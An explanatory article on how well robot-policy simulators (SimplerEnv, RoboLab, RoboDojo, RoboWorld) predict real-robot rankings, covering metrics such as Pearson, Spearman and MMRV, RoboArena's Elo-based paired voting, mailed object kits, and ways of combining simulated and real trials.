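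Li and colleagues aimed for SimplerEnv to rank policies in the same order as tests on real robots. They expected any simulator to be an imperfect stand-in for those tests, but wanted developers to be able to use theirs to check whether a change had improved a policy.

### Measuring agreement on four policies

Suppose a laboratory tests four policies on a real robot and in two simulators, with these invented results:

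| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 82% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 61% |
| C | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 36% |

Simulator Y's success rates differ from the real ones by 11.5 points on average, compared with 23 points for simulator X. But X is better for choosing between policies.

The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line:

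*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *xᵢ* is a policy's real success rate, *yᵢ* is its simulated one, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. An *r* of 1 means the points all fall on a rising straight line. X has an *r* of 0.98 and Y has 0.74. X's *r* is high even though its scores are far too low, because *r* stays the same when every score shrinks by the same factor.

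The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbouring policies, so both get 0.80, even though the two policies X swaps are five points apart on the real robot and the two Y swaps are 35 points apart.

Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to take the size of such mistakes into account:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ (|*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| × *vᵢⱼ*)

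*N* is the number of policies and *Rᵢ* is the real success rate of policy *i*. The factor *vᵢⱼ* is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy it is wrongly ordered with, then averages those gaps across all policies. A simulator that makes no ranking mistakes gets zero. X gets (0 + 5 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.5 points, or 0.025, and Y gets (0 + 0 + 35 + 35)/4 = 17.5 points, or 0.175.

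*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the correlation coefficient *r* can change a lot when the policies have similar real success rates. If four policies each succeed about 60% of the time and each is tested in 50 real trials, the standard error of each measured rate is about seven percentage points. Their measured order is then mostly due to chance, and no simulator could reproduce it reliably.

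### What SimplerEnv showed in 2024

Li and colleagues ran the same policies on real robots and in SimplerEnv, for about 1,500 trials in total. They replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm's joints until its hand followed the recorded path. To make the simulated images look like real ones, they pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm.

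The table shows how well three methods predicted the real results of six checkpoints on the Google robot, averaged over three kinds of task.

| Method | MMRV | Pearson *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| SimplerEnv, variant aggregation | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| SimplerEnv, visual matching | 0.056 | 0.924 |

SimplerEnv predicted real performance much better than the training-style error did. It also showed that the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the robot arm's appearance, while RT-1-X was less so. When the developers tested this by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more.

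The agreement between simulated and real scores depended on the joint settings and on how the simulated picture was matched to the real one. With worse joint settings, the MMRV for picking up a Coke can rose from 0.031 to as much as 0.100. Matching only some parts of the picture could make the agreement worse than matching none. On the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching, 0.142 with a matched background and drawer but an unmatched arm, and 0.050 with all three matched.

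The six checkpoints were easy to rank. Three came from different stages of RT-1's training, including the very beginning, so their real success rates were far apart. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system that runs real-robot tests without human supervision, later compared both SimplerEnv and that system with human-run tests on a WidowX arm. SimplerEnv's results agreed less closely with the human-run tests than the system's did.

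These results are out of date because they come from policies trained on real recordings, and developers have since found ways to score high on SimplerEnv by training on positions close to its test positions. The 2024 correlation between simulated and real scores does not apply to policies trained this way.

### RoboLab and a learned simulator

NVIDIA states on its leaderboard that policies rank in RoboLab as they do in the real world. The evidence in the *RoboLab* paper is a comparison with RoboArena, a test on real robots, using four policies: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and one based on PaliGemma, a vision-language model. The policies ranked in the same order in both tests, so the Spearman correlation was 1.00. The Pearson correlation was 0.68, but RoboArena reports ratings rather than success rates, so there is no reason to expect a linear relationship.

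With only four policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in 24. These four were also closely related and far apart in ability, with RoboLab success rates of 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4%.

One later pair of policies seems to rank differently in simulation and on real robots. NVIDIA's current RoboLab list has π0.5 at 28.0% and DreamZero at 25.7%. In June 2026, however, DreamZero was third on RoboArena, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. π0.5 was not in the top two, so it ranked below DreamZero if it was still on the list. The RoboLab gap is 28 successes in 1,200 trials, or 1.3 standard errors, so the two policies may be equally good in simulation. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy ranked above DreamZero on both lists.

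The original check also provides little evidence about RoboLab's current leaders, because the top two control the robot through language models and none of the four policies in the check did.

*RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that generates the video a robot's cameras would record. Its developers repeated RoboArena's trials inside this network for eight policies, starting each trial from the same first image as the real one. The Pearson correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989, and the Spearman correlation was 0.970, which is equivalent to about one swap between policies next to each other in the ranking. The test took 100 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. A correlation across eight policies is better evidence than one across four, but GPT-4o scored the generated videos, and models that judge robot videos make mistakes. A high correlation also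 does not show that the network gets the physics of any particular trial right.

### RoboDojo's two leaderboards

Chen and colleagues chose RoboDojo's 18 real tasks to complement its 42 simulated ones rather than copy them, so the comparison does not measure transfer on matched tasks. The real tests use the ARX X5, which is also the simulated robot, and two others, Piper and Piper X. Each policy attempts each real task ten times, and three people score every trial without knowing which policy ran.

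As of July 2026, ten policies had results on both leaderboards:

| Policy | Simulated success rate | Simulated rank | Real successes in 180 trials | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.91% | 1 | 23 (12.8%) | 1 |
| X-VLA | 6.52% | 2 | 6 (3.3%) | 5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.18% | 3 | 7 (3.9%) | 4 |
| StarVLA-α | 3.24% | 4 | 3 (1.7%) | 6–8 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 2.96% | 5 | 8 (4.4%) | 3 |
| π0 | 1.53% | 6 | 3 (1.7%) | 6–8 |
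| GR00T N1.7 | 1.31% | 7 | 3 (1.7%) | 6–8 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.08% | 8 | 13 (7.2%) | 2 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.14% | 9 | 1 (0.6%) | 9 |
| DM0 | 0.05% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The best policy and the two weakest are the same in both tests, but the order in between changes. The Spearman correlation is 0.63, or 0.85 without InternVLA-A1, which ranks eighth in simulation but second on real robots. Eleven of InternVLA-A1's 13 real successes came from two tasks on the Piper robot, stacking bowls and standing up bottles. On the ARX X5, it succeeded in only two of 60 trials, one more than X-VLA. Its higher rank on real robots may reflect the different robots and tasks rather than a fault in the simulator.

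The MMRV for this table is 0.032, which is lower than SimplerEnv's 0.056 even though RoboDojo's order is much less consistent. Most of the real success rates are below 5%, so even a bad ranking mistake adds little to the MMRV. MMRVs are comparable between studies only if the policies' real success rates are similarly spread out.

A simulated test is not always easier than a real one. Expert human operators completed all the real trials but only 76% of the simulated ones. However, the tasks differed, and the operators used virtual-reality equipment in simulation but a matching second arm on the real robots.

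### RoboArena: votes between two unnamed policies

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets volunteers choose the tasks and scenes for its hardware tests instead of trying to reproduce the same conditions in every laboratory. All the volunteers use the same type of robot, a Franka arm on a movable table.

1. A central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator sees only their network addresses.
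2. The evaluator arranges objects on the table and writes an instruction.
3. The two policies attempt the task one after the other, from starting conditions that the evaluator matches as closely as possible.
4. The evaluator votes for the better policy, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and explains the vote in words.

The votes become ratings through a method from chess called Elo. If policy A is rated *d* points above policy B, A's expected share of wins is

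1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In June 2026, The Next Web reported ratings of 1,924 for Spirit v1.6, 1,881 for NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and 1,763 for DreamZero. On this scale, Spirit v1.6's 43-point lead over Cosmos3-Nano-Policy means it should win 56% of their comparisons, and its 161-point lead over DreamZero means it should win 72%.

After each vote, a rating changes by a fixed number times the difference between the actual and expected results. If that number is 32, Spirit v1.6 gains 14 points for beating Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and loses 18 for losing to it. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same relationship between ratings and wins but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

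Ratings can look more precise than they are. If A wins 60 of 80 comparisons with B, its measured lead is 191 points, but the 95% interval runs from about 100 to 280. If a policy's true win rate against another is 56%, it would take about 400 direct comparisons to show that it is better, with the 5% risk and 80% power used earlier.

Atreya and colleagues also developed a version that accounts for task difficulty. Voters learn little about which of two policies is better when both fail a very hard task or both complete a very easy one. The method assumes that tasks fall into hidden groups, and it uses only the votes to estimate each group's difficulty and each policy's strength in that group.

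To test RoboArena's ratings, evaluators ran all seven policies on the task from each of 612 comparisons, 4,284 trials in total, and the team ranked the policies by average progress. Ratings from the 612 votes agreed with this ranking better than a conventional real-robot test with 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The evaluation somewhat favours RoboArena, because the votes and the reference ranking come from the same scenes and share many trials.

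The freedom to choose tasks also makes it hard to use RoboArena to measure the effect of a single change, such as moving the camera. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested how well the system resists dishonest evaluators.

### Unfinished comparisons

RoboArena gives evaluators a credit for each comparison they run, and they can use these credits to have others test their own policies. This keeps trials coming in, but it also means that many evaluators are competitors.

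The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to run comparisons but often did not finish all those the server assigned them. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons. At the time of the post, a Spirit AI policy near the top had this mark. The mark indicates uncertainty and is not evidence of cheating. The post does not name the teams or say how far the ratings moved.

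A policy's rating can rise if evaluators abandon comparisons it is losing. Suppose a policy is as good as its opponents and would win 50 of 100 comparisons. If evaluators abandon 20 of the 50 it is losing, it wins 50 of 80, and its rating rises by about 89 points. Hiding the policies' names makes this harder to do on purpose, although developers may recognise how their own policy moves. Counting abandoned comparisons separately and publishing each team's total would make the problem visible.

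### Mailed kits and shared test sites

The hard part of physical testing is giving everyone the same task. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off among three goals: testing on real robots, verifying that everyone did the same task and reported it truthfully, and letting many laboratories take part. Competitions provide verified tests on real robots but require travel. Simulators allow verification and wide participation, but without real robots. Standard object sets let many laboratories test on real robots, but readers must trust each laboratory's own report.

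ManipulationNet's organisers mail identical kits of objects to participating laboratories. Each laboratory sets up the task with its own robot, and a program on its computer gives the instructions and sends the results to a central server. The organisers score every submission by the same rules, and a person checks each one. One set of tasks covers physical skills and the other covers reasoning about language and images. The tasks are short and get harder in steps, so that a failure points to a specific weakness.

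Each laboratory brings its own robot to ManipulationNet, so a result measures the whole system. A better gripper could raise the score as much as a better policy, which is fine for a factory choosing equipment but makes the score less useful for comparing two VLAs.

| Physical test | What it keeps the same | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Robot model; starting conditions within each pair of trials | Tasks and scenes, which the volunteers choose |
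| RoboDojo, real tests | Robots, cameras, lighting and starting layouts | Only 18 tasks, with ten trials each |
| ManipulationNet | Objects, instructions and scoring | The robot, and the room it works in |
| *AutoEval* | The robot and its test scenes, which reset without a person | Tasks that the system cannot reset or score by itself |

### What robots can do outside the benchmarks

For the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed physical demonstrations and commercial use as of February 2026. They sorted 11 manipulation tasks into levels:

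| Status in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

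Roboticists said in interviews that warehouse picking succeeds more than 99% of the time. That figure is hardly comparable to the 99% scores on LIBERO. The warehouse machines are mostly purpose-built, work in surroundings designed for them and handle thousands of kinds of object, while a LIBERO policy performs 40 simulated tasks that it has trained on.

Rivière and Denain see transfer to new objects and places as the main obstacle, and found that few demonstrations test it. The exceptions were laundry and tidying, which Physical Intelligence's robots had done in homes they had not trained in. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but this was less of a problem because a slow robot can still be useful if it works 20 hours a day.

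Demonstrations can improve quickly without showing that a robot is reliable. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within three months. The company's robots used cameras and had no force sensors, which Holson had thought necessary for inserting a key or spreading peanut butter.

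To complete a challenge, a robot only has to succeed on video. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these tasks at about 52%. Holson warned that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15.

The newest large test is from November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a press report, Google DeepMind tested its new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task. These are relative gains, so an increase of 100% could mean going from 20% to 40%. Results for individual tasks vary widely:

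| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a hanging mug down and putting it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 used the model to pick car parts out of bins and put them in trays in the order the production line needed. After a few weeks of extra training, it succeeded 96% of the time. Because this was a real production task, the result is stronger evidence of usefulness than any simulated score. The report does not give the number of trials. The 95% confidence interval would be 87% to 99% for 48 successes in 50 trials, and 94% to 97% for 480 in 500.

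A robot that moves 1,000 parts a day makes about 40 mistakes at a 96% success rate and 10 at the 99% that Rivière and Denain require for commercial picking. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on how easily the robot or a worker can correct a mistake.

### The case for simulation and the case for hardware

Supporters of simulation cite its low cost and repeatability. SimplerEnv runs about seven times faster than real time on one consumer graphics card, and the Toyota study ran about 26 times as many simulated trials as real ones.

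People who trust only hardware tests argue that simulators leave out too much. Chen, Kimble and colleagues argue that good simulated results therefore often overestimate how well a robot will work outside the laboratory. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, a blog post that weighs simulation against hardware testing, adds that joints, motors and sensors often matter more than the control program. It concludes that the field needs every kind of test.

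*RobotArena ∞* (2025), which turns real videos into simulated scenes, notes that proving a simulator ranks policies correctly across many tasks would take the same large real-world test that the simulator is meant to replace. The paper compares simulated and real results for three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot, and the third failed in both.

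Testing on real robots does not guarantee a good measurement. RoboArena's conventional comparison test ran on real robots and still ranked policies poorly, because it covered too few tasks and scenes. Ten real trials can mislead a developer more than 500 simulated ones if the simulator ranks policies in the same order as real robots would. Finding out whether a robot will work at a particular site still requires trials at that site.

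### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Pooling simulated and real trials hides the difference between them. Suppose a policy for the ten-task design succeeds in 1,600 of 2,000 simulated trials and 30 of 50 real ones. The pooled result is 1,630 of 2,050, or 79.5%, with an interval of about 78% to 81%. This is almost the same as the simulated score of 80%, and the real score of 60% barely affects it. Running more simulated trials reduces the chance error but not the gap between the simulator and the real robot.

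For choosing a policy, the laboratory can use simulation to narrow the field and hardware to decide:

1. Run every candidate in simulation from the same 500 starting states.
2. Take the best two to the real robot, along with the baseline and one candidate that did badly in simulation. Without the weak candidate, the laboratory could not discover that the simulator had rejected a good policy.
3. Compare them blind and in random order, with a sequential test to save trials.
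4. Check the simulated order against the real one. If they disagree by more than chance, look first at the arm's movements and the camera images, as Li and colleagues did.
5. Repeat the check when a new kind of policy arrives, such as a language model that writes its own control programs.

For estimating the real success rate, the two kinds of trial need to share starting layouts. The laboratory rebuilds 50 simulated layouts on a real table and runs the policy in both. Suppose the results are:

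| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 28 | 8 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 12 |

The policy succeeded on the real robot in 28 of the 36 layouts (78%) where it succeeded in simulation, but in only 2 of the 14 (14%) where it failed. In simulation it succeeded in 36 of these 50 layouts, or 72%, compared with 80% over all 2,000, so the 50 real layouts were probably harder than average. Weighting the two real rates by the larger simulated sample corrects for this:

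0.80 × 28/36 + 0.20 × 2/14 = 65%

The standard error is about 5.7 points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 real trials alone, so the simulated trials add as much precision as about 25 more real ones. The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. In this example, the correlation between paired outcomes is 0.58. If it were 0.3, the 50 real trials combined with the simulated ones would be as precise as about 55 real trials, and if it were 0.9, about 240. SimplerEnv and RoboLab report correlations between the average scores of whole policies, so a laboratory cannot use them to predict the size of this benefit.

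The 50 layouts must be a random sample of the 2,000. If the operator skips layouts that are awkward to set up on the real table, such as a mug near the edge of the arm's reach, the estimate will be too high, and the simulated trials will not fully correct it.
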